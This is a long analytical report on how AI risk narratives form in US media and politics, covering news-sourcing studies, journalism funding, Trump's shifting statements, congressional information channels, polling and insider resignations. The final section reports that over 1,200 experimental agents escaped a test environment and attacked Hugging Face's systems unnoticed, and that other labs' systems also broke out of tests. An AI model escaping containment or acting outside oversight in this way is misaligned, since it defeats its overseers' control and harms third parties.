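In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. The Reuters Institute published their results in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, and the figure for academics in a follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted the people quoted in The New York Times, and Sanchis's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) analysed a worldwide sample for CARMA.

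| Study | Sample | Industry | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | 33% of articles | academia about 17%, government 5% to 6% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% of people quoted | 33% for all other sectors together; civil society was 3.5% of people mentioned |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles in 45 markets, January–June 2026 | chief executives alone were almost half of commentators | no comparable figure |

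Industry was prominent in every study, but the table can't show whether its share has grown, because the studies counted different things. Industry's prominence also depends heavily on what the articles were about. Nearly 60% of the British articles covered new products and other industry announcements, and a story about a product launch will naturally quote the company. For policy, it would be more useful to know who gets quoted in stories about regulation.

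Barakat also found that The New York Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat, who works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology, does not say how many articles were in the sample.

A source's employer is a poor guide to their opinions. The Canadian study listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the computer scientists reporters relied on too much. Both are now among the best-known people warning that AI could end humanity, but counting sources by profession would not show this change. Being quoted also doesn't make someone persuasive. In CARMA's 2026 survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, chief executives were among the least trusted sources on AI, and academics were the most trusted.

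### The tone of the coverage

American news about AI is gloomier than news from many other places. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared coverage from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to extract the moral of each story and judge its tone. Morals about scepticism, risk and greed were more common in North American stories, while morals about progress and cooperation were more common elsewhere.

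The researchers then applied the same process to 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. They estimated that 33% of the AI stories in North America were negative, compared with 41% of the other stories there. In the other regions, between 13% and 15% of the AI stories were negative. North American coverage of AI was therefore more negative than AI coverage elsewhere, but less negative than North American coverage of other subjects.

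When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since a story about a danger of AI is negative partly because it is cautionary. English-language outlets in China and the Middle East may also differ from the papers most people there read.

Coverage has become more critical since then. In CARMA's samples, the optimistic share fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026. But public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% over the same period. That is hard to explain if people simply take their opinions from the news, and many now use AI themselves.

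The British study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, privacy and other ethical questions. Three business titles, Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, published nearly a quarter of the 7,983 American articles included in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning.

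### Reporters paid by safety donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays reporters to cover AI in other organisations' newsrooms. Fellows train for three months, then spend nine months at a host such as CBS News, Time or MIT Technology Review, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Early-career fellows get $60,000 to $80,000 and senior fellows up to $110,000, according to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026). Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a grants database entry.

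In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter. NBC then added a disclosure to its article.

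OpenAI's complaint was about disclosure rather than the reporting itself, and it had a fair point. But the institute's grant was $150,000, less than 1% of the money Tarbell has received. Coefficient has given far more, and readers might want to know that whenever a fellow writes about AI policy.

People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows work under the newsrooms' editors, though none would discuss the arrangement on the record. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said Tarbell never directs coverage, and thought it telling that OpenAI had not addressed the findings. Tani, whose employer briefly hosted a fellow, still thought editors should think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Many newsrooms need the help. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech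 donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

A funder can also influence coverage by choosing which writers to pay, without having to tell them what to write. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, an article in a partisan newsletter, calls this "selection power". Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. But its notice on the effective altruist movement's forum, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, told applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". The newsletter's writer applied for a Tarbell grant as a test, expecting to be turned down. One refusal would prove little, since funders reject applicants for many reasons.

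The fellows' articles are better evidence. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 group's work and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. Its list also includes deepfakes, eating disorders, cheating, bias and the energy use of data centres, so the donors funded many stories about current harms, even if they were hoping for stories about extinction. Finding out whether the money changed the coverage would require comparing the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may be writing much the same stories.

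The timing also counts against the idea that donors' money made American coverage gloomy. Piper and Pearman studied coverage only up to September 2024, and Tarbell had just seven fellows in that year's class. Those fellows could not have set the tone of thousands of articles, and they had nothing to do with the even gloomier stories about other subjects.

Some people who deal with the fellows think the money has improved reporting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research and has been a source for the fellows, says they come better prepared than most reporters and make fewer factual errors. He also recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell.

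In October 2026 Tarbell began funding whole teams. It plans to give newsrooms and other media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a show by the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Tarbell's priorities include investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, as well as coverage of AI's potential benefits.

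Tarbell also runs Transformer, the publication that tracks super PAC money. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient as its main funder. Transformer still criticised safety super PACs for hiding their donors, which is some evidence that its editors are independent.

Other funders of AI journalism have different worries. The Pulitzer Center, which gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each, complains in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) that big technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

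### AI companies' payments to publishers

AI companies also fund news organisations. OpenAI is giving the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million and another $3 million in credits for its technology over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier provided $10 million, half of it in credits, for newspapers such as The Seattle Times to hire AI specialists, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI also agreed to fund four new local newsrooms for Axios itself, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

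Axios often reports on OpenAI's lobbying, so anyone who objects to Tarbell's fellow at NBC has reason to question this arrangement too. Tarbell pays reporters to cover the subject its donors care about, while OpenAI's money goes to local news. But reporters cover OpenAI far more than they cover Tarbell's donors.

Publishers also sell AI companies the right to use their articles, either to train models or to answer users' questions. By January 2025 OpenAI had links with 19 publishers and news organisations, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde. News executives see licensing as a source of new revenue, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). An editor might hesitate to investigate an AI company whose contract with the publisher is about to expire. However, Time and Vox Media both have deals with OpenAI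 and have hosted Tarbell fellows.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 instead of signing a licensing deal. Barakat's sample begins a few days later, and two-thirds of the people the newspaper quoted still came from industry. Licensing money from OpenAI can't explain that share. Deadlines and reporters' habits are more likely causes.

Licensing may have more effect on what chatbots tell people. The British think tank IPPR reports in *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) that ChatGPT drew on those three outlets more than on the BBC. It also found that AI companies pay for and prioritise some outlets, use others' work for free and leave out those that block access. As more people get their news from chatbots, AI companies will have some influence over whose reporting on AI policy those people see.

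### Paid campaigns

Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, can reach people through paid campaigns without persuading an editor. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that collects press reports, quotes CNBC on the group's $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. It also quotes a Wired investigation by Taylor Lorenz, who found that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz learned of the campaign when one of the agencies, SM4, offered her a part in it.

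A viewer of such a video would hear that China is dangerous, but might hear nothing about the sponsors' goal, which is for Congress to override state AI laws. The viewer might also not know that anyone had paid for the video. Federal rules on disclosing paid endorsements deal mainly with products, and election law deals mainly with candidates, so a video about China could fall outside both.

The message may not have the effect its sponsors want. In David Shor's autumn 2026 polling, which Mowshowitz quotes, large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action on AI even after the pollsters raised the risk from China.

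Advocacy groups can also get their claims into the news. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report claiming that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion. The New York Post covered the report and quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, on "AI doomerism", but didn't tell readers who funds his group. The $5.9 billion is many times what Coefficient has given to AI safety, so it presumably includes money for malaria and other causes.

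Safety groups also pay for publicity. Americans for Responsible Innovation bought advertisements against Lori Trahan's draft bill, and the Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator funds online creators who make content about AI risks. The institute advertises the programme publicly, which makes it easier to trace than an agency's private offers, but viewers of a funded video still won't know who paid unless the creator discloses it.

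### How much discussion a few articles can cause

The effect of news is hard to measure because editors tend to cover what people are already talking about. King, Schneer and White solved this problem in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017) by persuading 48 news outlets, most of them small, to publish certain articles at randomly chosen times.

In each of 35 trials, a few outlets agreed to write about a subject the researchers had approved within one broad area of policy, such as immigration or jobs. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, then picked one at random for the articles to appear in. The other week served as the comparison.

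In the weeks with the articles, people wrote about 13,166 more Twitter posts on the policy area than they would have otherwise. The researchers describe this as an increase of about 62.7%, but that figure compares a week's extra posts with one day's usual total. Compared with a full week's usual total, the increase is about 9%.

This is still a large effect for a few articles, and the public's existing interest can't explain it, because the week was chosen at random. The result makes it more plausible that Tarbell's grants, or a company's well-timed announcement, could change how much people talk about an AI issue. But King and colleagues measured how much people discussed a subject, not whether laws changed, and X is now very different from the Twitter they studied. Their main result also doesn't show that one subject crowds out another, which would require discussion of other subjects to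 fall as discussion of the chosen one rose.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some people who complain that extinction warnings distract from present harms also criticize the motives behind the warnings. An article in The Wire Science suggests that the people who build AI find it easier to talk about a hypothetical threat than to deal with the damage their products do now.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants, chosen at random, read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants then rated how worried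 they were about different risks.

People who read the extinction headlines became more worried about extinction but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants remained more concerned about present harms. The researchers do not seem to have wanted to defend extinction warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a favorable blog post about the finding, quotes Hoes calling such warnings "sci-fi doom".

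Shor's polling also suggests that people can hold both worries at once. It found that 64% of voters think AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% think AI is likely to cause widespread job loss in the next five to ten years. Those figures add up to 144%, so at least 44% of voters must believe both.

However, the experiments don't settle the question for officials. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, while critics such as Deborah Raji are more concerned about which problems governments act on. Committees have limited time, so an afternoon on rogue AI agents leaves less for biased hiring software. Testing whether this happens would mean tracking hearings and bills over several years to see if attention to present harms falls when attention to extinction rises.

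News coverage has limited space too, but it hasn't recently moved in the direction the critics fear. Worries about losing human oversight dominated the risk coverage that CARMA studied in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the focus shifted to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The shift may just reflect events in those months, and it came before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation.

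Campaigners also want to know which warnings lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue that extinction is a poor choice of warning because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and say their own message tests support this.

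Ten months later, AI's importance to voters jumped in the week or so around Coxon's resignation. A real person giving up a job is very different from an advertisement, so this doesn't refute the message tests. But campaigners who had stopped talking about extinction because of such tests would have been badly prepared for that week.

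## Politicians as sources and filters of AI narratives

Politicians hear about AI from journalists, lobbyists and donors, but they also give their own accounts of it. When a president dismisses a danger, reporters cover the remark, officials repeat it, and the rest of the party has to decide whether to agree. President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are a useful example because they seemed to change every few weeks, and because journalists learned a good deal about who was talking to him.

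### How Trump came to the subject

Trump said little about AI in the 2024 campaign. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) found his fullest discussion of it in a conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul. Trump worried that faked videos could start a nuclear war, but concluded that AI was coming anyway and that America had to lead China. The day after his inauguration, he stood beside Sam Altman to announce a $500 billion investment. An official told Smith that Trump's interest had grown once he saw how much AI companies could spend.

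Trump first met Jensen Huang of Nvidia on January 31, 2025. *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) reports that Huang and the investor David Sacks were among the first technology leaders to offer Trump a plan for competing with China. Their plan was to remove obstacles to development. Trump therefore had the idea of a contest with China before he met Huang, but Huang and Sacks may have added the conclusion that regulation would make the United States lose it.

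The best-documented case of someone changing Trump's mind on AI came in May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it could help people carry out cyberattacks, and a White House team had spent months on an order that would put new models through a government review. Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to scrap the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. This surprised Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who later got Trump to sign a slimmer version. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the original plan allowed 90 days for review, which Sacks and industry leaders said was far too long.

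That summer, Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk each told Trump they disliked the idea, and Trump did not go ahead with it.

Both episodes work fairly well as process tracing because we know what the executives wanted, that they spoke to Trump, and what he then did. But the sources are anonymous, and officials who lost the argument may prefer to blame Sacks's phone call rather than admit that the president disagreed with them. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump has always listened to a variety of experts.

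### From "hoax" to guardrails

On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" but that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. But the next day he posted that AI destroying humanity was a hoax, that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference run by *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Over the speaker, Trump told the audience that the robots would not be taking over.

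Three days before that call, the podcast's hosts had spent much of an episode describing the alarm over AI as an orchestrated campaign. Trump's posts made a similar claim, so he may have picked it up from them. But he had been calling things hoaxes for a decade, and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists examples ranging from the Russia investigation to climate change. Altman, who favoured slowing down, had also met Trump the week before, but that access evidently wasn't enough to persuade the president.

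On September 19 Trump announced an "AI Force" and said he would appoint an AI "czar". He gave few details and argued that the existing courts could deal with harmful uses of AI, according to Salon's *Trump thinks AI needs its own "Force" now* (2026). On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force, by then called the Super Intelligence Force. It would report to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that it would have 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Wiles had been arguing for more scrutiny, so having the force report to her may have given her side a foothold.

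On November 6, three days after the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, Trump recorded an interview with CBS. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, provided they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. About an hour after the interview, Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff, according to TheWrap's *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in '60 Minutes' Interview*. The election defeat is a more likely reason for the change than AI, but replacing Wiles removed one of the main advocates of oversight.

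On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on his next sentence. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* gives the same wording and cites the White House press pool. AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* has "globalist" instead of "robust". A president who opposes only "globalist" regulation could still sign a strict American law. But in every version he went on to reject "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so the broader reading is probably closer to what he meant.

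Trump's position changed less than the headlines suggest. He accepted the idea of guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax, and he attached the same condition about China in September and November. His government did more than his speeches implied. In the days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. In November, his task force also discussed how to get banks and energy firms to report attacks by AI agents, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

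### Renaming the technology

Hours before he announced the AI Force, Trump asked his followers to vote on renaming artificial intelligence "Superior", "Extreme" or "Supreme" Intelligence. Three days later he told the United Nations that it should be called "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

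On September 29, the day of the White House Accord, Trump signed an order making the change official. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't change existing regulations, contracts or the legal definition of artificial intelligence, but it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt.

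The official reason for the new name is that it better reflects what the technology can do. According to the article accompanying the text, the aim was to improve public perceptions. Researchers could test whether the new name does this by showing survey respondents one name or the other at random.

The new name may also confuse the debate about risk. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, and some campaigners want to ban it. The government now calls all AI "super intelligence", even spam filters, so an official could make a proposal to ban superintelligence sound like a ban on all AI.

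### The race with China

The condition Trump keeps attaching to guardrails comes from a policy narrative that America and China are in an AI race. According to this narrative, China is close behind, the leader will gain a lasting advantage, and rules that slow American companies will not slow Chinese ones. If all that is true, even a sensible safety rule may do more harm than good.

Financial Express' *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'* (2026) reports that Sacks used the argument against a pause, which he said "would hand the frontier to China". Clayton has described speed as a form of safety. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* quotes an interview in which he said, "The risk of not being first is high." House Speaker Mike Johnson wants "some guardrails" but also worries that America will lose its edge. The argument suits companies that want fewer rules, but someone with no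 financial stake in them could also reasonably fear a Chinese lead in a technology with military uses.

The weakest part is the claim that only America would be restraining itself. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Trump made the claim in its title to CBS. It is false, because China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping also called for more AI laws and for technology "always under human control". But much of China's regulation aims to control what people can read, so it doesn't prove that China would slow down for safety.

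Other critics question whether the race is worth winning whatever the risk. Altman wrote in September that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and asked for the government's help with international coordination. If the first country to build a very powerful system can't control it, being first is no advantage. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, which makes sense only if both countries face some of the same dangers.

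People who accept the frame still disagree about what to do. Huang wants the world, including China, to depend on American chips. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that more sales abroad would bring in more tax revenue for the military. China hawks want America to keep its best chips away from China. According to sources in Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump*, aides who disagreed with Huang and Sacks were reluctant to say so, though some of those sources were jealous of Huang's access.

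The hawks gained ground in November, when Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom the government was investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Trump defended him and pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. While Huang testified, Trump posted that he did not want to preside over a financial collapse, which suggests that the stock market now matters to his AI policy at least as much as China does.

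Some of Trump's own supporters reject his conclusion. In a letter, Steve Bannon and more than 50 other conservatives asked him to require testing and government approval of powerful models, according to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. After the midterms, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated in places where the party needed it to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*).

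### Effective altruism as an opponent

The administration also blames effective altruism for fears about AI. In mid-September the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called its ideology dangerous. Michael is now vice chair of Trump's AI task force, so his view of who is behind the warnings may affect which ones the task force takes seriously.

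Effective altruists are a convenient opponent. In the movement's own 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents leaned left, 75% were white and the average age was 32. Many effective altruists work at AI companies, so it is easy to portray a company's warning as the opinion of a small and unusual group. Pentagon officials may also have been thinking more about their dispute with Anthropic than about human extinction.

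Attacking the movement doesn't answer its arguments, but it can still work politically if Republican voters come to associate worry about AI with their opponents. Basu reports that people inside the labs fear this. So far the attacks have not stopped prominent Republicans from worrying. For example, Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in the state and called for slower AI development.

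### The filters around a legislator

Most members of Congress cannot call Huang directly and have no intelligence chief to brief them. Staff, party leaders and committee chairs shape what members hear about AI. Staff decide which requests and briefings to pass on, party leaders control much of what comes to a vote, and committee chairs schedule hearings and choose most of the witnesses.

Legislators' views can change over many such conversations. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that advanced AI had "freaked" him out. By 2024, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he told Politico that he would need to know the specific threat before legislating. By then Jay Obernolte, the task force's chair, was calling licences for advanced AI "the wrong path", after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Lobbying is one possible explanation. Another is that both men had learned more about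 the subject and no catastrophe had happened in the meantime.

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, is the largest study of who testifies to Congress. It covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Some kinds of witness gave much more analytical testimony than others, and partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they chose. A hearing can therefore look like a search for information even when the chair has already decided what the committee should hear.

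The same chair can also assemble very different panels. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Altman, an IBM executive and the AI critic Gary Marcus, so two of the three witnesses came from industry. In July, it heard from Amodei and two academics who warn about advanced AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Counting only the May hearing would make industry appear dominant.

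That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Guests at the first included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji. Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend, comparing it to a cocktail party for big technology companies. In 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that proposed at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to committees. The executives may have influenced that choice, but a Senate leader without 60 votes would leave hard questions to committees anyway.

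Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will decide whom the committees invite. Senator Ed Markey has already promised technology executives many subpoenas. But senators may learn little even from hostile hearings. When Huang testified in December, Spiering thought Democrats wanted to remind the industry who would soon hold power, while Republicans wanted to look independent of the industry.

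### Whose opinions politicians follow

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure whose preferences become law in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether the government should make a particular change. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which side major interest groups took. Then they checked whether the change happened within four years.

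Middle-income support predicted which policy changes would happen when Gilens and Page considered it alone. But when they put middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero, while the other two kept substantial effects. A change had about an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

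Newspapers reported that the study showed America was an oligarchy, which goes well beyond the evidence. The "affluent" in the study were people at the 90th percentile of income, about $146,000 per household in 2012, so they were mostly professionals, not people like Marc Andreessen. The study's model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

The most serious criticism is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so much agreement, a statistical model has few cases it can use to separate the two groups' effects.

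Gilens has replied that if middle-income people get what they want only when richer people want it too, they are lucky rather than influential, like the invented trade association that backed bills already likely to pass. That is a fair point, but a near-even split on the disputed questions is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary people have no influence at all. The study also found that even changes supported by 80% of the public happened less than half the time. This less famous finding may matter more for AI, because it means a popular AI law could easily fail without any company having blocked it.

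### How politicians misread the public

Politicians can misjudge public opinion even when they want to follow it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American state politicians how many of their constituents supported various policies, and compared the 3,765 responses with estimates from large surveys. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were contacting legislators more often in those years, especially legislators of their own party.

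Staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that the aides misjudged opinion in their own districts and states and tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more distorted perceptions. However, only about a hundred aides took part, and the link with these groups may run the other way, because aides who already misjudge their voters may seek out groups that share their view of them.

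Both studies covered issues such as guns and health care, on which the parties have long-standing positions. Opinion on AI divides less clearly along party lines, so politicians may not misjudge it in the same direction. But the suspected cause applies to AI too. An office that hears from AI lobbyists every week and from constituents twice a year could easily overestimate how many voters want faster development, or underestimate it after receiving a thousand emails from a safety campaign.

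Better information doesn't always change what politicians say. In September Trump's longtime pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned Republican candidates that "unqualified support" for more data centres was a losing position. The same week, Trump claimed that opposition to data centres had largely failed.

### What the AI polls measure

Most polls show that Americans want AI regulated. In a Quinnipiac University survey cited alongside the text of the renaming order, 71% wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A University of Massachusetts poll found that 57% thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well.

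Survey sponsors have reasons to ask questions that produce useful headlines, so results that don't suit them are worth looking for. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in technology, commissioned a Gallup survey in 2025. In it, 80% of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules.

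The wording of a poll question still affects the answers. In a 1941 experiment, 62% of Americans said the government should not "allow" speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should "forbid" them, although the two policies are the same. "Safety rules" and "guardrails" sound harmless, and a poll that asked about "government approval before release" or "regulations that help China" instead would probably get different answers.

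Polls find different levels of opposition to data centres. An August survey by the news outlet Heatmap found that 75% of respondents opposed data centres in their communities, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Another poll put opposition among Republicans at 47%, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. Party explains part of that gap, but people may also object more to a data centre near their homes than to data centres in general.

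A legislator reading these polls also has to consider salience, or how much weight voters give AI compared with other issues. Someone who wants strict AI rules but votes on petrol prices gives a representative little reason to take on the industry. AI was still well down voters' list of priorities in David Shor's polling, even after its jump in importance that September. Fabrizio's advice fits this pattern, since he told candidates to talk about electricity prices, power grids and water, which affect people whether or not they care about AI. And when CBS asked Trump why his party had lost, he blamed the candidates, the war with Iran, petrol prices and dissatisfaction with Israel.

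## Insiders, researchers and writers who speak out

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old researcher with no followers on X, announced there that he had resigned from Anthropic. AI's importance to voters jumped at around the same time, within a week or so. Better-known insiders had been giving warnings like his for three years and had received far less attention. Comparing his case with theirs helps show why some warnings spread and what they change when they do.

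### Why some warnings spread

Insiders can report what people at AI companies believe, which outside critics have to guess. Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares to do so. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning that the industry is reckless seems more likely to lower their value than raise it.

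Inside knowledge and personal sacrifice can't fully explain Coxon's reach, because people who left before him had both. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with two others, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives a later count for Coxon.

| Who resigned | Job | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | co-leader of an OpenAI safety team | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
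| Mrinank Sharma | senior safety researcher at Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | researcher at Anthropic, not on a safety team | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the 169 million views came from far fewer people. Even so, the gap is enormous, and greater seniority went with fewer views.

Wording may explain some of it. Sharma's resignation letter had footnotes, discussed several "interconnected crises" and announced a plan to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", but Leike's post was blunt too.

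Polls show that public opinion also turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Many Americans were already angry with AI companies when Coxon told them that the companies were endangering their lives. His account was new, so he needed other people to spread his message. He had that help, and it later became the main evidence against him.

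### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

On July 21 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had worked together to escape an isolated test environment. The agents had then attacked Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI noticing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also had AI systems break out of their tests.

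Two days after the disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident in his press release as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. The same day, Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, his bill with Lori Trahan. The Stanford Review cites these dates to argue that activists exploited the incident.

The press release is good evidence that the incident affected when Lieu acted, but weaker evidence that it affected what was in the bills, because few offices draft a bill in two days. Semafor was already describing Obernolte and Trahan's "lengthy proposal" in June. The previous autumn, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a Senate bill to require testing of advanced models, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) noted.

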